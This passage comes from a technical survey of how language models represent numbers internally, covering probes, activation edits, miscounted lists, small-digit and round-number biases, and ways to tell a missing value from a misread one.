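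The edits don't set the year precisely. The answer often stays the same over several steps and then jumps by decades. The answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, jumped from 40,000 to figures such as 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that these figures appear often in the training text as the populations of China and the world.

Edits to the birth year also changed the death year the model gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. That is partly reasonable, because people born later usually die later. But edits to one property had an average correlation of 0.58 with the answers about other properties, compared with 0.85 for the intended property. Part of each direction may therefore represent small and large numbers in general.

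El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether a birth-year direction also matters when the answer isn't a year. They asked three models questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and edited the state at the second name along that direction. These edits flipped the yes-or-no answer more often than edits in random directions did. The effect appeared only in roughly the first half of the layers, presumably because the model had already moved the information to other positions by the later layers.

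The advantage over random directions was small for latitude, but Llama 3 8B answered only 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly to begin with. The measure also counted every changed answer, while a stricter one would count only changes in the direction the edited year implies.

Levy and Geva got more specific evidence by editing single digits. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved the state to the opposite side of one digit's circle. For the tens digit, this should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. An equivalent linear edit succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the answer, but the model must also use something else.

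A patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that a model can use only part of what a probe reads. Mistral 7B correctly added 5678 and 1234 to get 6912. The researchers then copied in the state at the last digit from a run in which the first number was 9999. A probe can read the whole number 9999 from such a state, but the model took only the last digit from that position and answered 6913, as if the first number had become 5679.

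Štefánik and colleagues used their probe to correct wrong results. They constructed a vector that the probe reads as the right number and moved the model's internal state part of the way towards it. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. These are best cases, because the researchers supplied the right answer and chose the size of shift that worked best in each layer. Still, the vectors came from the probe, so the pattern it reads must overlap with the one later layers use.

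### Why it helps to follow the curve

All the birth-year edits above move the state in a straight line. That works well only if the states for different numbers lie roughly on a line, and often they don't. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.2 1B with long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution.

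They recorded the states at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. As the list's average rose from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the states moved along a curve. Changing the standard deviation moved them along a different curve. The output probabilities formed curves of similar shape. A state's position thus reflected both the center and the spread of the model's output probabilities.

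Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the expected number from 300 to 500. Moving the state in a straight line towards the average state for 700 shifted the expected number to 500, but the model's probabilities became much more spread out than in any list with a standard deviation of 100. When they moved the state along the curve, the spread stayed close to 100.

A made-up example with three possible answers shows why. Suppose the final states for 300, 500 and 700 are (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0), which lie on a half circle. The readout rows are (−1, 0) for 300, (0, 1) for 500 and (1, 0) for 700. At (0, 5), the scores are 0, 5 and 0, so 500 gets a probability of 0.99. The straight line from 300 to 700 passes through (0, 0), where all three scores are 0 and each answer gets a probability of one third. The average answer is 500 at both points, but the standard deviation is about 23 at (0,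 5) and 163 at (0, 0).

A linear probe that reads the value from the first entry wouldn't detect the problem, because it returns 500 for both (0, 5) and (0, 0). The output step also uses the second entry, which the straight edit removes.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the same effect in sums about people's ages. When the state moved in a straight line, the output probabilities were 2.6 times as far from the model's normal ones as when it followed the curve. In both studies, however, the curve runs through the average states for the values in between, so normal behaviour along it is less surprising.

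The curve also limits what a linear probe can do. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish lists averaging 300 from lists averaging 350. Its accuracy fell on pairs further along the curve, such as 400 and 450. In the half-circle example, the step from 300 to 500 goes up and to the right, while the step from 500 to 700 goes down and to the right. A probe that learned from the first step to associate "up" with larger numbers would be less accurate on the second.

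### The controls a number probe needs

With 5,120 weights and only 1,000 people, a linear probe can match any set of training labels, including random ones, so one has to retrain it with the numbers shuffled among the people. Heinzerling and Inui did this and found no directions that predicted the shuffled numbers. They also found none when they kept the right numbers but replaced the states with random vectors. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter control, random numbers of equal length, which shows how much the probe gains from the length of the number alone. For birth years, one could similarly shuffle the years only among people of the same profession and century.

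The test also has to use people who were not in the training data, since a probe could otherwise memorise which state goes with which year. A separate test leaves out some years altogether, as Kadlčík, Štefánik and their colleagues did with numbers. A probe that has seen many people born in 1902 may recognise that year as a category, as it would a country, without learning that it lies between 1901 and 1903. If the probe can also place an unseen year correctly, the states must reflect the order of the years.

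Values outside the training range are even harder to read. One could train a probe on people born between 1800 and 1950 and test it on people born later. A probe that has only learned the typical birth year of each profession would keep returning years from before 1950. Kadlčík and colleagues tested only numbers between 0 and 999, and two of the four numbers their probe misread in the smallest Llama model were the ends of that range. But failing this test doesn't prove that the state lacks the value, because a linear probe may also fail outside its training range if the states lie on a curve.

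The last control is a second probe, trained on the number the model actually writes. The two probes have the same labels wherever the model answers correctly. Heinzerling and Inui trained their probe on the model's own answers, so its high R² shows that the state predicts those answers, but not that it contains a better estimate than they do.

Finding that out requires applying both probes to questions the model gets wrong. Suppose it writes 1900 for Popper, who was born in 1902. If the state contains only the number the model is about to write, a probe trained on correct years should also return something near 1900. If that probe returns 1902, and also returns the right year for many other people the model gets wrong, the state contains information that the written answer lacks.

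## Finding cases where the state holds one number and the output gives another

Testing whether a model's internal state contains a better number than its written answer requires a task, such as counting, where the model makes many errors and the right number is certain.

### Lists that models miscount

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on counting the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15. Qwen2.5 32B counted all 20 lists of ten common English words correctly, but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. Its usual answer for lists of eleven was 12. It got none of the lists of fifteen right and tended to answer 14.

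For the probes, they used 520 lists of common words, with 40 lists of each length, and recorded the last layer's state at the position where the answer begins. They trained a linear regression to predict the true count from this state, then tested the regression on lists left out of training, rounding its predictions to whole numbers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Model's accuracy | True count read correctly when the model is wrong | Model's wrong answer read correctly |
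|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89 | 86 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | 90 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 96 | 76 |

A probe trained on shuffled counts was right about 7% of the time, roughly what random guessing among 13 lengths would give. Always guessing the most common true count among a model's errors would be right for 11–26% of those errors.

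The probe remains accurate on the lists the model gets wrong, which is better evidence than the number of lists on which the probe is right and the model wrong. For Qwen2.5 32B, there were 131 such lists, a quarter of the total. But the probe was right on 92.3% of all lists and the model was wrong on 29.6%, which would produce about 142 such lists even if their errors were unrelated.

The last column comes from a second probe, trained on the number the model wrote. It did worse than the first probe in every model, though it should have done at least as well if the state contained only that number. The output step computes the written token from the same last-layer state. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 have a single token for each of these numbers, so the state fully determines their wrong answers, but the probe recovered only 73–76% of them. The low scores therefore show that a linear regression recovers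 the wrong answers poorly, not that the state lacks them.

Qwen and Gemma models write numbers one digit at a time, so for lists of ten or more items they choose the last digit one position after the probe's reading. When the researchers supplied the first 1 for a list of eleven items, Qwen2.5 32B gave a probability of 0.885 to 2 as the next digit, making the wrong answer 12, and only 0.111 to 1, making the correct answer 11. For these longer lists, the probe shows that the count was available one step before the model made its error.

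The probe may also be detecting the length of the prompt in tokens rather than the number of items. In the Qwen models, each common word in the published examples is one token, so a list of eleven words is also eleven tokens long, and a model could represent prompt length for reasons unrelated to counting. Lists of random strings can separate item count from token length because they take about four times as many tokens. All seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate at counting these lists than lists of common words, so splitting items into more tokens doesn't explain the errors.

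The probe generalized to unseen lengths that fell between those in its training data, but not to longer ones. When the researchers left out one length between 11 and 14, the probe still read it correctly more than 70% of the time. When they trained it only on lists of up to ten items, it never read a longer list correctly, and its average prediction stayed near 10.

Ait Hou and colleagues also moved the state from the average state for the number the model gave towards the average state for the true count, much as Rana moved states between answer centroids. At best, this corrected 28–43% of errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items in three models. But in Gemma 2 27B, a similar move cut accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists the model had counted correctly. Asking the model to write out the items before counting worked much better, and all three models tested this way reached 97–100% accuracy.

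*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that when Llama 3.2 miscounts a list that repeats one word, a linear probe can still read the right count at the layer where the wrong answer forms. This suggests that an MLP block overwrites the count late in the network.

### Numbers in two notations

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models to compare two numbers instead of producing one, with questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed, seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the right answer only 50–70% of the time.

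The researchers trained a linear probe on the state at the last token of the prompt to predict which number was larger. The probe was trained on 8,000 questions, while the model saw one worked example before answering. They also fine-tuned each model on the same 8,000 questions, which gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,600 new questions.

| Model | Written answer | Probe | Written answer after fine-tuning |
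|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 |

Fine-tuning raised the average from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. Much of the original gap may therefore come from the probes' extra training. But fine-tuning also changes the internal states, so this result doesn't show that the original states and output step could have produced these answers.

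The probe might also be doing the comparison itself, because it can subtract one number's logarithm from the other's if the state contains both logarithms. To test this, Yuchi and colleagues trained separate probes to read each number's size and compared the two readings. For numbers within about 15% of each other, this method did no better than guessing. In four of the seven models, the probe trained on the comparison did much better on close pairs, which suggests that those models had already compared the numbers. In the other three, it did about as well as a probe that estimates the ratio of the two numbers.

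The written answers of the two weakest models depended little on the numbers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the position where the worked example had the right answer. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, its choices switched to the other position. Mistral showed a milder form of this bias. A model that always picks the same position scores about 50% on balanced questions, regardless of what its state contains. Giving five worked examples, with the right answer in alternating positions, removed the bias in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. Even with these examples, the small models were near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other.

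### Comparisons that contradict the model's own numbers

One can also look for mismatches without access to internal states. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the length of each river. They did the same for nine other quantities, including the heights of mountains, the populations of cities and the atomic numbers of elements. They used three measures:

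pairwise accuracy = share of comparisons the model answers correctly

numerical accuracy = share of comparisons in which the model's two stated numbers are in the right order

internal consistency = share of comparisons in which the model's choice agrees with its stated numbers

Across the models, comparing the numbers a model gave for two items identified the right item more often than asking the model to choose between them. The smallest models, with one to two billion parameters, chose barely better than chance, although the numbers they gave often implied the right choice.

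To find out what drove the choices, Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues: which item came first, which was more popular, and which had a name that tends to occur near words such as "longest". These cues are hard to separate from knowledge, because famous rivers are often long. The researchers therefore selected comparisons in which each cue favoured the right answer exactly half of the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were in the right order. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

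risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

The order of the names had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. Qwen3 1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the right answer was in its preferred position. For popularity, the same ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. In the largest models, accuracy was around 1.5 times as high when the model's own numbers were in the right order, but in most of the smaller models this mattered less than the order of the names.

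The numerical measure has some advantages over the pairwise one. The researchers asked for each number in three ways and kept the model's most probable reply. If that reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the truth. For the comparisons, they counted all twelve prompts (six wordings in two orders), so a strong preference for the first item produces an error in one of the two orders for each wording. Averaging the log-odds over both orders, as Yu and colleagues do for multiple-choice options, would show how much of the gap remains without this preference.

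The number a model states is also not necessarily the one it uses. When asked directly for the heights, Qwen3 32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 metres for Grand Colombier. When asked which was lower and allowed to reason first, it gave 1,482 and 1,547 metres and chose Mount Davis. That choice contradicts its direct answers but is correct, since the real heights are 979 and 1,534 metres. The two prompts produced different numbers, so the contradiction could have arisen without the model storing one number and stating another.

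### Confidence in the state and in the reply

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model gives in its output with a probability that a probe extracted from its internal states. The main model had 8 billion parameters and was specially trained to forecast news events. It ended each forecast with the probability that the forecast was right. The probe was trained on forecasts with known outcomes to estimate that probability from the model's internal states.

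The model was overconfident. When it stated a probability of around 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at around 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated numbers and 0.044 for the probe. But the stated numbers and the probe were about equally good at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones (AUC 0.758 and 0.756, respectively). Replacing each stated probability with the accuracy usually observed at that level might therefore have worked as well as the probe.

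In another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better, with an AUC of 0.783 compared with 0.691. It still had a clear lead when the researchers excluded replies that had already mentioned a probability in their reasoning. The study is only partly comparable with the counting experiment, because a single forecast has no correct confidence that the state could contain and the reply could fail to give.

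### Uncertainty and a fixed bonus

The main objection to all of these studies is that a model can give a wrong answer without its internal state holding the right one. The output may contain nearly the same information as the state, and a small bias toward one number may be enough to change the answer.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with those of probes on the same models' internal states. In one example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe favoured "no". Liu and colleagues found that most such disagreements, which some researchers had likened to lying, occurred where the model or the probe was unsure. Only one of three datasets had many cases in which both were confident and only the probe was right, and the probe also made many errors in that dataset.

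The model's answers and the probe each carried some information that the other lacked. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. Extra training again closed much of the gap between model and probe, and a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

A simple formula shows why uncertain answers are easy to change. Suppose a model has to choose between 24 and 20, and its log-odds depend on the evidence in its state and a fixed bonus for 20:

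log-odds(24, 20) = evidence for 24 − bonus for 20

Suppose the evidence favours 24 over 20 by 1.5 nats, but the model adds a bonus of 2 nats to the score for 20. The log-odds of 24 are then −0.5, and the model answers 20 with a probability of 0.62, while a probe that reads only the evidence would return 24. If the evidence favours 24 by 3 nats instead, the log-odds are 1 and the model answers 24 with a probability of 0.73. The bonus changes the more likely answer only when the evidence favours 24 by less than 2 nats. Subtracting the bonus from the score for 20 raises the probability of 24 to 0.82 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

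Villuri and colleagues tested how much of a mismatch such a correction can repair. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but much of this information was also available in the model's logits, where the difference between "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. This difference was positive for every conclusion, which explains the answers, but it was usually higher for valid ones.

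They then fitted a single constant to 29 of 30 types of argument, subtracted it from the difference on the remaining type, and repeated this for every type. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%, while the probe reached 90%. Four worked examples had almost the same effect as subtracting the constant. The examples moved the average difference from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero and kept the conclusions in mostly the same order.

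The probe had a smaller advantage over the output in larger models. In Qwen3 4B and 8B, its AUC was only about 0.01 higher. That difference can still be useful, since the probe was right on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly.

These experiments use yes-or-no questions about logic, so the results may not carry over to questions with numerical answers. But the experiments show why a number probe has to beat both the model's written answers and the model's own scores after such a correction.

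### Pulls that a constant can't remove

A constant works only if the pull is similar across questions. The next table uses two invented questions, one whose correct answer is 24 and one whose correct answer is 20. In both, the evidence favours the correct answer by 1.5 nats. Positive log-odds mean the model answers 24.

| Pull towards 20 | Correct answer | Evidence for 24 | Size of pull | Log-odds | Log-odds after adding 2 |
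|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 24 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fixed | 20 | −1.5 | 2 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Depends on the question | 24 | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Depends on the question | 20 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The correction makes both answers right when the pull is fixed, but both wrong when the pull depends on the question. In the second case, no other constant would make both right. The question whose correct answer is 24 now has lower log-odds than the one whose correct answer is 20, so any constant large enough to correct the first makes the second wrong. The evidence differs only in sign across the four rows, so a probe that reads it would be right every time.

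Villuri and colleagues found a more extreme failure when they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters. In one version, the AUC of the 4B model's logit difference fell to 0.03, which means it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Shifting the threshold couldn't fix this. Even an ordinary offset can depend on the prompt's wording. A constant fitted to one wording gave 77–83% accuracy on wordings with similar offsets, but only 63–75% on wordings whose offsets differed more.

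For number answers, the formula needs a separate bonus for each number n:

score(n) = evidence for n + bonus for n

In the counting experiment, Qwen2.5 32B scored 12 higher than 11 by 2.1 nats for a list of eleven. Subtracting slightly more than that from the score for 12 would correct this answer, but it would also lower the score for 12 on lists of twelve, most of which the model counts correctly. Subtracting a constant can give correct answers at both lengths only if 12 leads 11 by more on lists of twelve than on lists of eleven. The probe results don't show whether this is the case, because they don't include the model's scores for both numbers on every list.

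In the notation experiment, a fixed bias towards one position could explain much of the gap. The effect of alternating the worked examples supports this, at least for Llama 2 and Mistral. A fixed bias is less likely to explain the river and mountain comparisons. The order of the names could act like one, but popularity favours different items in different questions. Uncertainty also affects these comparisons. In the largest models, choices matched the stated numbers more often when those numbers were far apart, so a conflicting cue had more influence when they were close.

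### Telling missing values, misreading and pulls apart

The first check is whether the model gave a number at all. Qwen3 8B gave neither "yes" nor "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies to Villuri and colleagues, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong answer. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, separate the two with a pair of margins:

gate margin = highest logit of any candidate answer − highest logit of any other token

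value margin = logit of the right candidate − highest logit of any wrong candidate

A negative gate margin means the model's next token won't be one of the candidates. If the gate margin is positive but the value margin is negative, the model outputs a wrong candidate. For numbers with several tokens, one would have to compare the probabilities of whole numbers instead.

For candidates with wrong answers, the next step is to probe the state for the right value. Karim and colleagues gave models prompts that set KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe recovered the right word in 74% of the cases where Qwen2.5 3B chose a wrong one, against about 2% by chance. A similar test for numbers needs the controls from the counting study and a probe at every position where the model chooses a digit. If these probes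 do no better than the controls, the value may be missing from the state, but a different kind of probe might find it.

If the probe succeeds, the researcher can compare it with the output's scores after correcting them for any fixed bias toward certain numbers. The correction is a constant for each number, fitted on some questions and applied to others. If the corrected scores are as accurate as the probe, the output step has kept the information and a fixed bias explains the errors. If the probe is still more accurate, the output step may decode the state incorrectly, or the bias may vary between questions.

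Removing the evidence helps distinguish these two explanations. Karim and colleagues replaced the value in the prompt with "[REDACTED]" and measured the preference that remained. In the example with 24 and 20, this would change the log-odds from −0.5 to −2, the full size of the bonus. If the output had ignored the evidence, removing it would change nothing. Removing it would also change nothing if the state had never contained the value, so this check has to come after a probe has found the value there. The placeholder may itself affect the answer, so Karim and colleagues suggest comparing several ways of removing the evidence. For a remembered fact such as Popper's birth year, one could replace the name with an invented one, though the invented name may still suggest a country or a period.

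Strengthening the evidence is less useful for finding these cases. When Karim and colleagues repeated the right value close to the question, Qwen2.5 3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400, even with 1,024 tokens of filler. The repeated value could have outweighed a pull toward a wrong answer, but it could also have given the model an easier way to get the right answer than the one that had failed.

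Intervening on the state is a more direct test. The researcher moves the state from 20 towards 24 along the direction that the probe reads and records the log-odds after each step. If the output misreads the state, the log-odds should hardly change. If there is a pull, they should rise about as much as on questions the model answers correctly, but from a lower starting point. The table summarises the expected results for the example with 24 and 20.

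| Check | Value missing | Output misreads the state | Fixed pull | Pull depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the right number | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Constants fitted on other questions | Don't help | Don't help | Repair most errors | Repair some errors at most |
| Removing the evidence | No change | No change | Same preference for 20 in every question | Preference for 20 varies |
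| Moving the state towards 24 | No reliable direction | Little change | Log-odds rise | Log-odds rise |

Real errors may have several of these causes. In the 0.6B model that always answered "yes", a fixed offset accounted for most of the gap, but the probe still ranked conclusions better than the output did. Researchers can estimate how much each cause contributes by applying the constants first and then repeating the other checks on the remaining errors.

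## Tracing default numbers learned in training

Models may give several kinds of wrong answer because they favour numbers that were common in their training text. They write small digits too often, they tend to give round numbers when they miscount long lists, and some give the same wrong count for lists of many different lengths. In each case, researchers can look for the part of the network that favours the number, switch it off and see how many errors disappear. Proving that the training text is responsible is harder, because it would mean training a model again on different text.

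### Small digits

In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and financial records, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the proportion of numbers that start with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. One reason for this pattern is that many quantities grow by percentages. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 reaches 10,000 after growing by 11%.

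*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that the digits in the training text of the open model OLMo 2 closely follow Benford's law. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) counted six million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents and found that the frequencies of their first digits were within one or two percentage points of those the law predicts.

To test whether models reproduce this skew, Shao and colleagues put together seven types of maths problem, including sums, equations and number sequences. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. An unbiased model should therefore write each digit about 10% of the time. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1s often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were too rare. The other five models also wrote too many small digits.

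The skew was stronger in wrong answers. Shao and colleagues took the first digit where each wrong answer from Mistral 7B differed from the right one, and the distribution of these digits was close to Benford's law. They suggest that a bias toward small digits causes some of the errors. But ordinary arithmetic mistakes could produce a similar pattern. If a model multiplies the wrong numbers and writes the result correctly, that result is still more likely to start with a 1 than with a 9, because products tend to follow Benford's law.

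In another of their tests, which requires less arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify the last number in a sequence and double it. When a sequence ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, the model took 1.81 as the last number. It was clearly more accurate when the correct digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9.

### From late layers to single neurons

Shao and colleagues used the logit lens to find where in the network the preference for small digits arises. They selected arithmetic problems on which the model was uncertain and found layers where the digits 1, 3 and 6 were about equally probable. In the layers that followed, the probability of 1 rose fastest. When the model's answer was a large digit, that digit had usually begun to stand out in earlier layers, whereas small digits became strong only in the last few. This is what one would expect if a late part of the network increases the scores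 of small digits.

To find that part, they measured how strongly a vector favours each digit. They applied the output step to the vector, ranked all tokens in the vocabulary, and calculated:

selectivity for digit i = sum of the ranks of all ten digits / rank of digit i

For example, if the digit 1 ranks 10th and the other nine digits each rank around 110th, the ranks add up to about 1,000. The selectivity is about 100 for 1 and about 9 for each of the others. In the middle layers, the whole state's selectivity was most similar to the attention output's. In the late layers, where the bias appears, it was much more similar to the MLP output's.

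Each neuron in an MLP block contributes one of the block's stored vectors. Shao and colleagues calculated how selective each vector was for each digit and combined these scores across all neurons. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the training text. This correlation is less striking than it sounds because it is based on only ten digits, and any two quantities that fall steadily from 1 to 9 correlate strongly.

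### What removing the neurons changes

Switching off neurons gives more direct evidence. Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons most selective for the digit 1, but only while the model was writing a digit. In one example, a model correctly worked out that 366k = 5856 but then gave k as 161. With those neurons switched off, it gave the correct answer, 16.

The table summarises results for four types of problem. The shares of the digit 1 are averages over all four, and the other columns give the lowest and highest values.

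| Model | Share of digits that were 1, before and after | Problems that went from wrong to right | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% → 10.2% | 0.18–1.36% | 0.00 to +0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% → 11.0% | 0.35–1.94% | −1.42 to +0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7% → 13.7% | 3.49–5.05% | −0.80 to +1.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% → 12.5% | 1.16–2.14% | −0.40 to +0.53 |

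In Llama 2 and Mistral, the intervention removed most of the excess 1s but corrected very few answers. Across the sixteen combinations of model and problem type, it corrected between 0.2% and 19% of the wrong answers, with a median of about 2%. The 19% was for Gemma 2 on equations, where the model made few errors to begin with.

In Qwen2.5, the intervention corrected 5.05% of the equation problems, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of the problems must have gone from right to wrong. When a model is unsure, any disturbance can correct some answers and make others wrong, and Shao and colleagues did not compare their intervention with switching off the same number of other neurons. The results show that these neurons make the digit 1 more frequent, but link them to only a small part of the errors. Shao and colleagues also don't claim that the digit frequencies in the training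 text cause the bias.

### Round numbers

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies round numbers, common dates and small integers as the numbers that dominate training text. In the British National Corpus, 100 occurs about 17 times as often as 99. If a model added the natural logarithm of this ratio to its score for 100, then 100 would gain 2.8 nats over 99 in every question.

In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (January 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka asked Claude Sonnet 4, o3, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to count the items in lists of cities, chemicals, phone numbers and other things. In their initial experiments, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten, and for some models nearly all were. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, only about one in ten would be a multiple of ten. To limit this tendency toward round numbers,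 they used lists of 7–17, 85–115 and 550–650 items in the main experiments.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the round answers to uncertainty, and rounding is a normal way for people to express uncertainty. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), speakers use round numbers when they don't know the exact value or when precision is unnecessary. Listeners usually take a number like 50 as approximate and one like 52 as exact.

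Whether rounding is sensible for a model depends on what its internal state contains. Suppose a list has 97 items, and the state only indicates that every count from 95 to 105 is equally likely. Then rounding to 100 does no harm, because 100 is as likely to be right as any other answer and has the smallest expected error. But if the evidence in the state favoured 97 over 100 by 1 nat, a bonus of 2.8 nats for 100 would still make the model answer 100.

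A bonus for round numbers can also be reasonable if round counts are more common. Someone who publishes a list of films may well stop at exactly 100. But in the experiment, the researchers drew the number of items at random from each range, so 97 was as likely as 100. They asked only how many items there were and did not say whether an estimate would do.

Ríos-García and colleagues did not measure the models' uncertainty or examine their internal states, so their results are consistent with both explanations. It is also unclear how close the round answers were to the true counts, because the text describes answers "rounded to the nearest 10" while the graph counts all multiples of ten. For a list of 97 items, an answer of 100 would suggest that the model had a good estimate, but 150 would not. In a model with open weights, a probe for the count could help show whether the internal state contains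 a more precise number than the round answer.

Models' tendency to give round numbers probably varies by question. Ansari found that instruction-tuned models avoid multiples of ten when they can choose any number in a range.

### Whether frequency affects the state or the output

The frequency of a number could influence an answer in two places. It could change how the internal state represents the number, or it could give the number a bonus at the output. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, looked for an effect on the state. They counted the whole numbers from 0 to 10,000 in four collections of training text and described each collection with a single exponent α:

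count(N) ∝ N^α

The number 100 appears ten times as often as 1,000 when α = −1, but only about three times as often when α = −0.5. For nine base models (models without instruction tuning) trained on these collections, the internal states for different numbers were projected onto a line. In all of these models, large numbers tended to be squeezed together, much as on a logarithmic scale. This compression was weaker in models whose training text had flatter number frequencies. Models with less compression were also better at identifying the larger of two numbers.

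The result suggests that frequency affects the state, but it is a correlation based on only four collections of text, and models trained on different text usually differ in other ways too. It also covers only the gradual decline from small to large numbers. The formula gives 99 and 100 almost the same frequency, so it can't explain why a model would answer 100 more often than 99.

Compression in the state doesn't necessarily influence the answer either. Cacioli found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the distances between number states were close to logarithmic throughout the upper half of the layers. Durations and lengths showed the same pattern, yet both models performed at chance when comparing two durations or two lengths. Cacioli also moved the states along a direction that represents size. In an early layer, this changed the models' comparisons about four times as much as moves in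 random directions did. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much.

*Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured how much a model's states for the same number vary. In three models, the states for common numbers varied more than those for rare ones, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. But the study used only 26 numbers, and small numbers are usually more common, so size may explain part of the pattern. A common number such as 10 also has many uses, and its states may vary because they contain information about the current use, so more variation doesn't necessarily mean less precision.

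Lovering and colleagues found that in problems such as the one about coloured marbles, base models gave worse probabilities when the two numbers in the prompt differed more in frequency, while instruction-tuned models gave better ones. The answer to a marble problem is a colour, so a bias towards outputting common numbers can't directly explain this. However, numbers that differ greatly in frequency often also differ greatly in size, which makes it clearer which colour is more likely.

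The experiment with digit neurons is the best evidence for an effect at the output, because when Shao and colleagues changed the late layers, the digits in the answers changed too. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports a pattern that could arise either in the internal state or at the output. When models counted the words or letters in a list, their accuracy depended more on how common the right number is in web text than on how large it is. The internal state may represent common counts more precisely, or the model may round its answers, which would also make it right more often on lists of 100 items than on lists of 99.

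The paper also describes a way to separate frequency from size by comparing a common number with the two numbers below it and the two above it, whose average equals the common number. Adding a probe to this design would help show where frequency has its effect. If frequency affects only the output, the probe should be equally accurate on lists of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 items, while the model's wrong answers cluster at 100. If frequency affects the internal state, the probe's errors should also cluster at 100.

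Frequency could also weaken the connection between the state and the output. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) found that the directions that encode a count are almost at right angles to the readout rows of the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Garcia attributes this to how rarely digits in training text stand for the result of counting, so that training does little to align the two. The model would then convert its count into digits poorly, making it easier for any bonus at the output to determine the answer.

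### A count that stays at 8

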